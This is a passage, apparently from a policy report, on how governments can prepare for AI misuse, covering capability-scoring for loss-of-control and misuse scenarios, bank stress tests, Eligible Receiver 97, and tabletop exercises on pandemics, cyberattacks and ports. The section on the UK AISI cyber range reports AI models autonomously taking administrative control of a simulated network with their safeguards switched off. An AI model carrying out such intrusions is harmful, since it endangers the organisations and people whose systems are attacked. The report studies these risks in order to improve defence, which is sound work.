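As with the no-regret options that RAND's players chose, a capability can pass despite significant side effects. The "insurance" rule counts the catastrophic scenarios in which a capability would help and nothing could replace it:

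$$\text{Insurance}(c) = |\{s : N = 1,\ E \geq 2,\ S \geq 2\}|$$

An invented matrix of three capabilities and four attacks shows how the rules can give different results. Two of the attacks are severe enough for the insurance rule to apply.

| Capability | Ransomware in hospitals (S = 1) | Power grids fail worldwide (S = 2) | Local outbreak (S = 1) | Pandemic (S = 2) | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
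| Coordinate agencies | E2, X1, N0 | E2, X1, N0 | E2, X1, N0 | E2, X1, N0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shut down hosted AI models | E2, X2, N0 | E3, X3, N1 | E1, X2, N0 | Not applicable | 1 | 1 |
| Distribute medicines | Not applicable | Not applicable | E3, X1, N1 | E3, X1, N1 | 2 | 1 |

Coordination helps in every scenario, so it scores 4 on the no-regret rule. It scores 0 for insurance, on the assumption that agencies could cope, if imperfectly, without a formal arrangement. Medicines pass the no-regret rule in both outbreaks, but they count as insurance only in the pandemic because the other outbreak isn't severe enough.

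Shutting down AI models scores 1 on each rule, for different reasons. Against ransomware, it is moderately useful and moderately disruptive, which satisfies the no-regret rule. In the grid attack, it would change the course of the crisis but severely harm people who depend on the models. That harm rules it out as a no-regret measure in this scenario, but it still counts as insurance because the insurance formula has no limit on side effects. A government using the insurance rule would have to consider the harm separately.

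Neither formula includes deployability. The counts indicate how widely useful a capability is, but the planner still has to check which useful capabilities need work in advance. If officials could set up coordination within hours of an attack, coordination's score of 4 would be a weak reason to spend money on it now.

The scores also depend on which scenarios are in the library. If someone added two more local outbreaks with the same ratings as the first, medicines would pass the no-regret test in four of six scenarios instead of two of four, and shutting down models would pass in one of six instead of one of four. The scores would change even though nothing in the world had. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody assigns weights to the scenarios, the mix of scenarios in the library determines them. Their fixed questions at least make the choice of scenarios visible, so another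 team can object to it or draw up a different set.

### The pilot results

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 capabilities. They did the ratings themselves, rated no capability more than twice, and describe the results as illustrative. A full matrix would take thousands of judgments, ideally from a large panel of outside experts with overlapping assignments, so that their agreement could be measured.

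They judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation before the crisis. The gap between what a class of scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. They argue that the gap is smaller for biological and cyber threats because governments can draw on existing institutions, while capabilities that deal directly with AI companies' infrastructure are harder to produce at short notice. This seems plausible, since governments had epidemiologists and cybersecurity agencies long before they worried about AI. If so, a government preparing for misuse has less to build from scratch than one preparing for loss of control, though it would still have to expand what it has.

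The number of necessary capabilities also varied across scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team rated up to 12 of the 13 as necessary, so a government missing any one of them might gain little from having the others. Biological scenarios had few necessary capabilities, which suggests that gradual improvements would help more there. But raters may be too ready to call capabilities necessary, and rating almost all of them that way gives a government little help in choosing among them.

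Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the two top-ranked capabilities under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities with a major effect and no severe side effects. Coordination often helped but rarely met that standard. Institutional mobilisation qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use ranked first, at 32%.

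Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking stays stable in a fuller study, a government could start work before deciding how much risk to accept. They recommend first naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and reviewing the government's contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators, both of which they consider cheap. The advice is sensible, but the agreement between rules supports it less strongly than it appears to, because every rule requires at least a partial effect. A capability that meets this requirement in many scenarios therefore has an advantage under all of them.

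The results for the worst cases rest on even less evidence, because only seven scenarios count as existential. The team had also not rated the severity of the cyber scenarios. The insurance rule depends on that rating, so the pilot gives little guidance on insurance against cyber misuse.

### From a list of needs to a budget

Leaving out probabilities lets a government draw up a list without agreeing on a forecast, but makes it harder to divide up money. GAO raised this problem in 2005 about the American scenarios, which the department had chosen without regard to their relative likelihood. GAO could not see how the department would decide which gaps to close first. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their ratings rank priorities but don't show how to divide resources. They also don't specify what should trigger investment. This hardly matters for naming a lead agency, which costs little,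 but it matters a great deal for a stockpile of medicines that could expire before anyone needs them.

The matrix also assumes much of what simulated crises are meant to test. Raters assess each capability for a moment when a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act. RAND's players disagreed even about who had attacked them. A capability could score well in every column and still go unused while ministers argued.

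The most important limit is that the "deployable" rating assumes a generically competent government, so the matrix shows what a crisis would require, not what any particular state has. Two countries with very different laboratories, budgets and laws would get the same result. Mengesha and colleagues reply that this is deliberate, because capacity varies by country and needs its own audit. For instance, a country can cut off computing power more easily if the data centres are on its own soil. They see comparisons between countries as the natural next step, with allies working from one shared list of needs.

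Separating the two questions is reasonable, because planners who start from what they already have may not notice what is missing. The Department of Homeland Security did something similar when it told its working groups not to let their knowledge of current resources limit their thinking about what a major event would require.

The audit could use the framework that Gandhi and colleagues tried on Australia, though their trial suggests that finding the data would be difficult. They found a health security index with useful detail on biological risks but no equivalent for cybersecurity, and often struggled to get recent information.

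The matrix lists needs without quantities, so it does not provide the standard of adequate resilience that the trial lacked. It could establish that a country must be able to distribute medicines in a pandemic, but not how many doses or how fast. The American list did suggest target levels, which working groups derived from the consequences described in the scenarios. Adding such levels to the matrix would mean deciding how large an attack to plan for, which would bring back some of the forecasting that the method was meant to avoid.

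Even with targets, the United States struggled to measure its capabilities. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) describes several attempts. Officials spent nearly $15 million over three years on one assessment system, which they tested in ten states and then abandoned because it took too much time and produced no meaningful data. A six-state pilot meant to measure progress towards the target capabilities was also labour-intensive and no more informative. An earlier nationwide survey, in 1997, had relied on states to report their own readiness, with no controls to check the accuracy of their answers.

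## The case for measured tests and live drills

Supporters of measured tests give much more weight to observed performance than to self-reports. The nationwide American survey of 1997 relied on states to describe their own readiness. In June of that year, the Department of Defense let a team of government hackers attack its networks without warning the people who ran them. An official at a tabletop exercise may be sincere about what her staff would do, but she has probably never watched them do it in the middle of the night without email.

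Inventories have the same weakness, since they can list a hospital generator that doesn't start. The cybersecurity agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada made this point in a joint statement to company boards. According to Professional Security's *Five Eyes on AI*, the agencies said that having controls was not enough and that leaders "must be confident those controls will perform during a real incident".

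Measured tests and live drills are needed more to confirm that a response would work than to find its weaknesses. A discussion alone can reveal that no minister in the room knows who can order a shutdown, which would probably delay the order. But the ministers' agreement that the response would work is hardly evidence that it would.

### The bank stress test as a model

In early 2009 investors didn't know which American banks could survive the recession, and they had little faith in what the banks said about themselves. The Federal Reserve and other regulators responded with the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, a test of the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the US banking system's assets.

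Every bank faced the same "more adverse" scenario, in which house prices fell by 22% in 2009 and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. Each one estimated its losses and earnings over two years from the loans and securities it actually held, and the regulators reviewed and adjusted the estimates. They then worked out how much capital the bank would have left. Capital is the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. In simplified form, the calculation was

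$$\text{shortfall} = \text{required capital} - (\text{starting capital} + \text{earnings} - \text{losses})$$

In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published the results bank by bank. Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America. The ten had a month to submit a plan and six months to raise the money, with the Treasury ready to provide capital if private investors wouldn't. Nine met the deadline without more public money, but the car lender GMAC had to get capital from the Treasury.

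Most AI tabletop exercises lack four features of this test:

- All the banks faced a common adverse scenario, so regulators could compare them. RAND also gives several groups the same crisis, but each group plays the same imaginary committee, and nobody learns whether the health department is readier than the energy department.
- The regulators used each bank's actual balance sheet. RAND's players don't bring a staff list or a budget.
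- The result was a published shortfall in dollars. "Faster attribution" is a reasonable request, but a treasury can't tell from it how much to spend or when to stop.
- The banks had a duty to fill the gap by a fixed date. A research institute has no such power over the government it advises.

Regulators ran the bank test entirely on paper. They could do this because money is easy to count and lenders have long records of how often borrowers default. Governments have few comparable records of how they respond to AI misuse, so they would have to get some of the numbers by having people carry out response tasks in tests and drills.

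An invented case shows how much those numbers can matter. Suppose criminals use AI to disable the computers of 40 hospitals, and the government wants all of them working again within six days. It has 60 qualified engineers, who work in teams of five and stay at one hospital until they finish. If a repair takes three days, each team can restore two hospitals in time, so the country needs 100 engineers and is 40 short. If a repair takes four days, each team can restore only one, so the country needs 200 engineers and is 140 short. Officials in a discussion could easily say "three or four days" without noticing that the difference more than triples the shortfall. A drill at one hospital would give them a much better idea of which figure to use.

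Stress tests can produce precise shortfalls that are still wrong. American unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, worse than the 8.9% assumed in the adverse scenario of that year's bank stress test. In July 2010 European supervisors passed 84 of 91 banks, including Ireland's two largest, and by the end of November Ireland had needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. How demanding a test is depends on its scenario, and the designers of an AI test have much less history to guide them.

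Publishing the figures is also riskier for a government than for a bank regulator, because a list of the hospitals that would take longest to recover would help an attacker choose targets. This may be one reason Britain keeps its National Capabilities Assessment internal. A government could give the figures to auditors or a parliamentary committee in confidence, but that would remove most of the public pressure to act on them.

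### Eligible Receiver 97

Eligible Receiver was a series of exercises that tested how the US military planned for and handled crises. The 1997 exercise ran from 9 to 13 June and was the first large one about an attack on information systems, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified briefing. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted set of slides, lists "no-notice" crisis planning among the programme's objectives. Network managers heard about the attack before they were out of bed on Monday morning and were relieved to learn it was only a test, according to Route Fifty's *Federal agency leaders fall behind hackers in security expertise* (1998).

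The attackers came from the National Security Agency (NSA). They played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies towards those countries, as Martelle (2018) explains in *Eligible Receiver 97*, a study of newly declassified documents. The organisers only simulated the attack on civilian power and telephone systems, but they based it on weaknesses they had found in the real ones. The NSA team actually attacked defence networks, breaking into many military computer systems with commonly available tools and disrupting email and telephone service. The exercise also included physical events. In one, people playing North Korean special forces seized a real ship.

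On the other side, a team from several agencies had to recommend a response. The Joint Staff set up a crisis action team in the National Military Command Center while its ordinary work continued, so some staff followed the procedures they would use in a real emergency.

The defenders did badly. The Joint Chiefs concluded that the military had little ability to detect or assess a cyberattack and great difficulty tracing one. They found no structure for coordinating the defence of the department's networks, and considered national decision-making too slow for the attacks. Keith Abernethy, who led target selection for the NSA team, said in a video made after the exercise that his side had the defenders "on the run by the third day" and had used only about 30% of what it could have.

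RAND's players had raised several of these problems in discussion two years earlier, at much less expense. The live exercise added proof that the break-ins were possible, which was useful because the Pentagon had been treating the threat as a future one. RAND's participants had liked the idea of a protected core of essential systems, and in November 1996 a Pentagon advisory board recommended paying for one. GAO's *DOD's Information Assurance Efforts* (1998) reports officials' explanation that the department's strategic review, dated May 1997, had decided against acting until the threat matured. In June 1997, the NSA team was inside the department's networks. Officials were still giving GAO the same explanation in June 1998, so even a successful break-in did not change every decision.

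A real intrusion followed in February 1998, when hackers got into military computers across the country as American forces prepared for possible operations in the Gulf. Investigators worried about a coordinated attack but couldn't establish who was responsible. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. The Joint Chiefs wrote that the incident, known as Solar Sunrise, confirmed the exercise's findings about warning, detection, attribution and unresolved legal questions. They were judging their own exercise, but the military had clearly failed again to identify its attacker quickly, and it hadn't fixed the problem in the eight months since the exercise.

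In December 1998 the Department of Defense created a joint task force to defend its networks. Martelle traces the task force directly to the exercise, and today's US Cyber Command to the task force through several reorganisations. Solar Sunrise also showed that the old arrangements were inadequate, so the exercise was probably not the only cause. GAO's *Information Security* (2001) found that the department had by then set up computer emergency response teams in each of the military services.

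Repairs to the networks themselves went less well. After the exercise, the NSA began sending the weaknesses it had found to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which ran many of the department's computer centres. GAO's *DOD Information Security* (1999) still found weaknesses in every area of general computer controls. GAO was following up its own 1996 audits, not the exercise, so this doesn't show which of the NSA's findings remained unfixed. It also found that some computer centres had reported problems as fixed when they weren't, because the agency hadn't always checked independently and in time. Someone other than the person responsible for fixing a weakness therefore needs to confirm that it has been fixed.

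Compared with the bank test, Eligible Receiver strained real staff and systems but gave budget officials little information they could use. Its final report described a shrinking technical staff facing a growing task, according to the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021), but the declassified briefings give no figure for how many more people the department needed.

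### A measured attacker and no defenders

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack or defence. The range, called Zero Energy, represented a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. An AI model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without human help.

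Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cyber range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took five hours. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

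Some conditions made the attack easier than AISI had intended or than it might be in practice. A setup error gave the models too much access at the start, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's built-in protections. Other conditions may have made the attack harder. The NCSC noted that many real company networks may be less secure than this one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, and a skilled person steering the models could have improved their results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of what the models can do, but their success rate could be lower against a network that people are defending.

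The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no human or AI to respond to incidents. The result is strong evidence about the threat, because a government can no longer assume that a well-configured network will withstand an attack by itself, but it is very weak evidence about how well a government would respond, since the test included no response. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

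The test gives defenders a time to beat. An attack that began at six in the evening and took the median time would finish at about 9:25 the next morning, soon after the day staff arrived. The fastest run would have finished before midnight. An organisation that monitors its network only during office hours could lose it before anyone had a chance to intervene.

A test with defenders would show whether they could use that time. AISI could launch an unannounced attack one evening, with a real security team on its normal rota, and record when the first alert appeared, when someone read it, when the team isolated the affected machines, and which services it had to shut down to do so. Running the same attack without the team would show how much difference the team made.

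To test the government's part, evaluators would also need to know how long the company took to call the authorities and how long specialists took to arrive. They should then repeat the test with many victims at once, because a national team that rescues one company in six hours might have nobody left to send if 99 others were attacked at the same time. At the median price in AISI's test, 100 attacks would cost $16,800, although a real attacker would have other expenses.

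AISI has already done some work in this direction. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised simpler tests for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described adding defensive tools to the institute's ranges. In another experiment, AISI ran AI agents on a copy of its own systems, with the same defences as the originals. One basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. This result is worrying, but it measures only a software defence. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation between parts of the network and will test attackers starting both outside and inside it, but neither change would add human defenders.

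Governments can also measure defenders' skills without staging an attack. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which staff used AI to look for unknown weaknesses in the government's own public code and fix them. Officials chose real code because a high score in a synthetic test doesn't necessarily mean staff can find and repair real faults. Such sessions could show how many faults a team repairs in a week, but not how it would perform during an attack.

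### What a drill leaves out

Defenders of tabletop exercises reply that live tests take far more time and staff. A RAND session takes two hours, whereas Eligible Receiver occupied five military commands and many other agencies for most of a week, and Zero Energy took five months to build. AI also improves quickly enough to make such a test obsolete, and Zero Energy was obsolete after its first use. The NCSC expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to those of the Astra models to appear during 2027, so a government that spends two years preparing one large exercise may be rehearsing for the wrong attacker.

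Smaller tests are part of the answer. An evaluator can telephone an agency's emergency number at night and time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act. This costs almost nothing, and many larger plans assume that such a person can be reached quickly. But small drills don't show whether agencies can work together, and poor coordination between agencies was one of the main failures in 1997.

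Live tests can also disrupt the services they are meant to protect. Defence staff were still restoring systems after Eligible Receiver when the Department of Defense prepared its slides on the results. The organisers did not cut off anyone's electricity, and no responsible government would release a pathogen to test its laboratories. A government could instead time the laboratories with harmless samples, or have volunteers queue for dummy pills, but much of the pressure that real harm to the public puts on decisions would be missing.

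Ministers are harder to include because they have little time, and a drill that lasts for days may need them for only a few minutes at unpredictable moments. Even the military's own policy planners struggled to take part in Eligible Receiver. Major General Byron of the US Marine Corps complained in an *Observation Report* that the organisers had designed the exercise around intelligence gathering and tactical responses, with no explicit role for his planning directorate. When its officers tried to explain what a strategic attack by a foreign state would mean for policy, others dismissed this as irrelevant to the exercise. Only four of them took part extensively. Byron also reported that it was hard to tell a series of crimes from an attack on the country, the sort of question RAND's players spend their two hours on.

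A drill can only test agencies and powers that exist, and this is the hardest limit to get around. Eligible Receiver could reveal that nobody was coordinating the defence of the military's networks, but it couldn't test the task force that the department created the following year. If no law allows a minister to make a company switch off an AI model, a drill can't measure how long it would take to issue that order. Officials can still discuss who should hold such a power, what evidence they would want before using it, and what they would do if the company refused. Because AI misuse is such a new threat, much of the response to it may still be at this discussion stage.

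## What exercises on AI misuse have found

Most published exercises on AI misuse have been discussions or games. NATO's Cyber Coalition gave defenders real technical work, but AI was peripheral to it, as The Irish Times observed. The findings therefore come mainly from what people decided, argued about or asked for. Their value depends on who the players were and what the organisers asked them to do, and both varied widely.

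### Engineered pandemics

In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological risks, held a tabletop exercise with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. The 14 players included biotechnology executives, security scholars and the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of the exercise.

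In the scenario, an extremist group in the fictional country of Ankovia poses as a biotechnology start-up to buy what it needs. It then engineers a virus using biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data. When the exercise opens, 821 people have died, the virus has reached 13 countries, and scientists have found signs of genetic engineering. Four weeks later, the World Health Organization has declared a pandemic emergency and investigators have identified the group. A year after that, the virus has killed 60 million people and a vaccine is only just becoming available.

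The players spent the first two moves discussing how the group might have used the tools and how AI had changed the risk. In the third, they became members of an international commission of inquiry and judged proposals for preventing another attack. They never played the role of a government, and their recommendations could not affect the outbreak because it followed a model that fixed the vaccine's arrival at day 400.

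The exercise assumed the 60 million deaths, so they don't measure anyone's readiness. In the model, a tenth of infected people need a ventilator, and everyone who needs one but doesn't get it dies. By the end, about 86 million people need one, and the world has about 658,000. To test the response, the organizers would have had to ask officials how they would allocate the ventilators.

The commission considered six ways to stop people from misusing biological design tools. Players judged how well each would work, whether it was feasible, and how much it would hold back useful science.

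| Measure | What the players thought |
|---|---|
| Managed access, which makes users prove a legitimate purpose before they can use the most powerful tools | The most promising option: moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done properly |
| Incentives, such as grants that depend on following biosecurity rules | Good support, especially at national level |
| Screening built into the tools to catch dangerous designs | Potentially effective, but the technology is immature |
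| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but doubtful against a determined attacker |
| Punishments, such as prosecution or sanctions | Sharply divided, with doubts that countries could agree on enforcement |
| Controls on the data that developers use to train the tools | The least support: hard to do and potentially damaging to research |

Managed access depends on telling legitimate users from impostors, which would be difficult in this scenario because the fictional attackers included trained virologists and had already fooled their suppliers with a fake company. Severance and colleagues describe no attempt to rerun the plot with managed access in place, so the high rating is the players' opinion of a policy they hadn't tested. The players did see that the policy would conflict with the academic habit of sharing tools openly.

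None of the players wanted to wait and see how the risk developed. They agreed that AI was lowering the scientific barriers to biological weapons, but some thought substantial barriers remained because an attacker still needs specialised materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. One player argued that states need AI less because they usually have the expertise already.

The players also judged the scenario plausible. Their opinion was informed, but the exercise didn't test whether the tools could do what the scenario assumed. Some players had commercial interests in the subject. Two of the 14 came from Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, and several players cited that industry's voluntary screening of orders as a model for AI developers.

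RAND's Viral Uplift exercises dealt with a similar subject but gave the players a crisis to manage. Shenk and colleagues, who published the results in April 2026, describe the series as being about AI misuse, but its pandemic begins when a virus that someone generated with AI escapes by accident. Several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons, so the players had to deal with the threat of future attacks as well as the outbreak.

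Their conclusions about detecting and containing a disease should also apply to a deliberate release, because doctors treat the same illness either way. Their views on deterrence are harder to apply, because after a deliberate attack a government would need to find the culprit and might expect a second release in another city.

The players' advice depended on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier", which makes existing kinds of biological threat worse, or a "game changer", which creates new ones. It also depended on their judgments about when to escalate and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop.

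NTI's players also valued disease surveillance, but they rated managed access highest. Their task probably explains much of the difference. A commission of inquiry looks for ways to prevent the next attack, whereas officials responding during an outbreak want to know where the virus is. Surveillance also helps with natural outbreaks, though it can't help people who fall ill before the first alert.

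### Criminals using a government-backed model

Between 15 and 20 senior officials took part in each of the exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila developed the exercises, and Shamir and colleagues published the findings in July 2026. In the scenario, criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the fictional government had publicly funded the company behind it. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a firm the government considered a strategic asset.

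In the first turn, the officials could at least press the developer to close abusive accounts or add safeguards, and could threaten to withdraw its funding. But they had no reliable way of their own to assess what the model could do, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, which might be biased. They also spent time arguing about whether the attacks were a national crisis or a more routine problem.

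The second turn introduced a competing open-weight model that was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety constraints. Criminals could now switch to it, so closing their FlowGPT accounts would achieve little, and the government lost its leverage. It could still protect likely targets, pursue the criminals and work with other countries, none of which required the developer's help.

This second turn makes it possible to check which of the officials' six priorities would still help when there is no cooperative developer. A structured flow of information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage, would have helped in the first turn. It would do little about a model whose developer wants nothing from the government. Three other priorities would help whichever model the criminals used:

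- agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis
- reviews of how exposed infrastructure and government systems are to AI-enabled attacks
- specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk, which officials found more useful than broad warnings or silence

In the second turn of the exercise, the model crosses borders, so international agreements that can take effect quickly would matter more. But officials found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

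The remaining priority was independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. Government testers can download an open-weight model and examine it without anyone's permission, which is easier than getting information from a reluctant company. But they can't recall the model if they find something dangerous. AISI, one of the organisers, does this kind of testing, so the priority suits it. The need still seems real, because a government without its own testers would have to trust the company.

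The officials' argument about whether there was a crisis is particularly good evidence because it shows what they did, rather than what they said they would want. A threshold would have shortened the argument. For example, a government could agree in advance that the cabinet will meet if attacks close three hospitals for more than a day. However, attacks spread thinly over hundreds of small businesses might never reach a fixed threshold.

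### A contest over American ports

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the exercise for members of Congress that DiMolfetta reported. According to CSIS's account, *Red Kraken*, members of two House committees played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The scenario was set in summer 2027. The Chinese military had effectively quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that US forces would need. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) adds that the exercise would examine what might follow if China obtained AI on the level of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

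Both sides had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional targets, such as ports, freight rail and airports. The other five included logistics software, login credentials and misinformation. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

The lawmakers first spread their defences across both groups. The AI concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while rail and aviation kept running. In the second move, the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. The AI attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers and terminals. In the third move, it attacked undefended software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, corrupting the information the military used to make decisions.

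CSIS concluded that an adaptive attacker moves towards whatever the defender neglects. The game's rules made that result likely. Suppose a defender has 20 tokens and puts two on each of the ten targets. An attacker with only ten tokens can put five on each of two targets and win both. Real attackers have a similar advantage, so the rules aren't unreasonable, but because the advantage was built into them, the result isn't evidence that it exists.

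The gaps in the lawmakers' defences are more informative, because the rules didn't determine them. By the second move, they were protecting the places where cargo is loaded but neglecting the commercial systems that route it. Members of Congress decide what to fund, so a habit of thinking first about physical sites could affect real budgets.

SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that the participants also struggled to coordinate with the private companies that operate the networks and to judge the risk of escalation. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes one participant, Representative Michael McCaul, as saying afterwards that it was time to gain a "decisive American lead in the AI race". The exercise did not test whether such a lead would have kept the ports open, though pursuing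 one may still be good policy.

### Influence campaigns, new tools and a draft playbook

In RAND's Societal Warfare games, China exploited public anger about job losses and AI safety, so AI was as much a source of grievance as a weapon. RAND ran the games between June 2025 and April 2026, with players including former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers.

Besides the difficulty of attribution, these players worried that state and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign and have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies. This seems likely, but everyone in the games played a federal official, so no one represented a governor or a city police chief.

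RAND also reports that players concluded that hostile messages succeed because their audience already distrusts government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. The players' discussion can suggest this explanation, but establishing it would require research on real audiences.

On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 executives from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise. In the scenario, an adversary in a Pacific crisis was using AI to attack Army networks continuously, faster than human defenders could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools would help, according to *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an Army release reposted by EIN Presswire. Each executive made suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials.

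Technology companies recommended tools at the Army's AI cyber wargame, and the Army plans to buy some and test them in two cyber defence units. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* quotes Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, as saying that he wrote down 19 things, "and none of them are a product". His main conclusion was that the Army must decide how much risk to accept from AI agents, including when they may act against an attack without waiting for a human.

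In CISA's two exercises in 2024, companies and officials worked on a more practical question, which according to CISA was how they would share information during a security incident involving an AI system. Such incidents only partly overlap with AI misuse, since someone can break into a company's chatbot with ordinary hacking tools and without misusing AI. Players in many other exercises asked for playbooks, and CISA's second group had a draft of one to try out.

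### Actions, requests and recommendations

After-action reports often mix what players did during an exercise, what participants said was needed, and what the organisers recommended or decided afterwards. The table separates these three kinds of evidence.

| Exercise | What players did | What participants said was needed | What organisers recommended or decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI and Munich Security Conference | Rated six measures and preferred managed access | An international forum on AI and biology | Research on safeguards, national AI safety institutes, a global platform |
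| Viral Uplift | Gave advice that depended on how much they thought AI changed the threat | Surveillance and early warning above all | Capabilities and playbooks that address the players' main questions |
| Germany, Netherlands, France | Debated whether they faced a national crisis | Thresholds, defence reviews, independent testing | Presented the priorities as the officials' own |
| CSIS | Protected transport hubs and left commercial services exposed | A lead over China in AI, according to one member | More AI-run games, a lasting law on sharing threat information, grants for states |
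| Societal Warfare | Struggled to attribute attacks in time | Better links with states and allies | Faster attribution, named lead agencies, efforts to build public trust |
| US Army | Executives proposed AI tools | A policy on when AI agents may act alone, according to Eubank | Trials of some tools in two units |

The behaviour in the second column is the strongest evidence, although it only shows how those people acted under those rules. Requests are weaker evidence because players gave up nothing to make most of them, as in the Robot Insurgency sessions. The last column contains the organisers' own judgment, which readers can easily mistake for a result.

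In NTI's report, Severance and colleagues state that the recommendations are their own and may not reflect the players' views. Their second recommendation, that governments set up institutes for AI safety and security, doesn't appear in their account of what the players discussed. Their third includes building support for the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI founded. CSIS similarly advises Congress to fund more games of the kind it had just run. Both organisations know their field and may well be right, but their exercises are not evidence for these proposals.

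### Problems that recur

The problem raised most often was the lack of an agreed threshold, though this concerned four different decisions. The European officials wanted to know when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. Viral Uplift's players were concerned with when to escalate against another state or group. NTI's players wanted an international forum to discuss which AI capabilities should trigger intervention, and Eubank wanted to know when an AI agent may act without a human. A government could settle one of these without making progress on the others. The crisis threshold is probably the easiest to settle, since a cabinet can adopt it without the agreement of a foreign government or an AI company.

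Several groups also depended on private companies. The European officials needed the developer to tell them what its model could do, and the lawmakers in the CSIS game had to coordinate with port and railway operators. CISA built its exercises around what companies and government should tell each other.

However, the players disagreed about whether governments should reduce this dependence. The European officials thought the developer's account might be biased and wanted their own testers. NTI's players broadly agreed that developers should lead on safeguards because they understand their tools better than regulators do. Both positions may be reasonable in their own setting, since many developers of biological design tools are university scientists with no share price to protect, although NTI's group included company executives. A government that followed the NTI players' advice would still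 need testers to check whether the safeguards worked.

Slow attribution was a serious problem in the Societal Warfare games and the Robot Insurgency sessions. It was less of a problem in other exercises, largely because the organisers told players who was responsible. NTI's players learned at the start of the second move who had released the virus, and the European officials knew from the beginning that they were dealing with criminals. These exercises are therefore not evidence that attribution would be easy.

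Unclear authority appeared in two forms. Sometimes several bodies could act and nobody had settled which would lead. RAND recommends naming a lead in advance for influence campaigns that cross state lines, and the European officials wanted institutions to coordinate the government's response. In other cases, such as the Army's AI agents, it was unclear whether anyone was allowed to act. Exercises are good at exposing the first kind, because two participants will both claim the decision or both avoid it. Asking a lawyer may be a cheaper way than an exercise to identify the second kind.

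Evidence of weak links between federal and state governments comes mainly from the United States so far, and mainly from one series of exercises. CSIS's proposal to extend cybersecurity grants for state and local governments is consistent with this finding, although the players in its game all represented the federal government.

Weak coordination between countries was a more common finding. The European officials disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with close allies or more broadly, perhaps even with adversaries. RAND's players wanted allies to jointly attribute attacks, and NTI's wanted an international forum without a new treaty regime. Even the three European exercises included only one national cabinet at a time, so they could not test whether another government would share what it knew.

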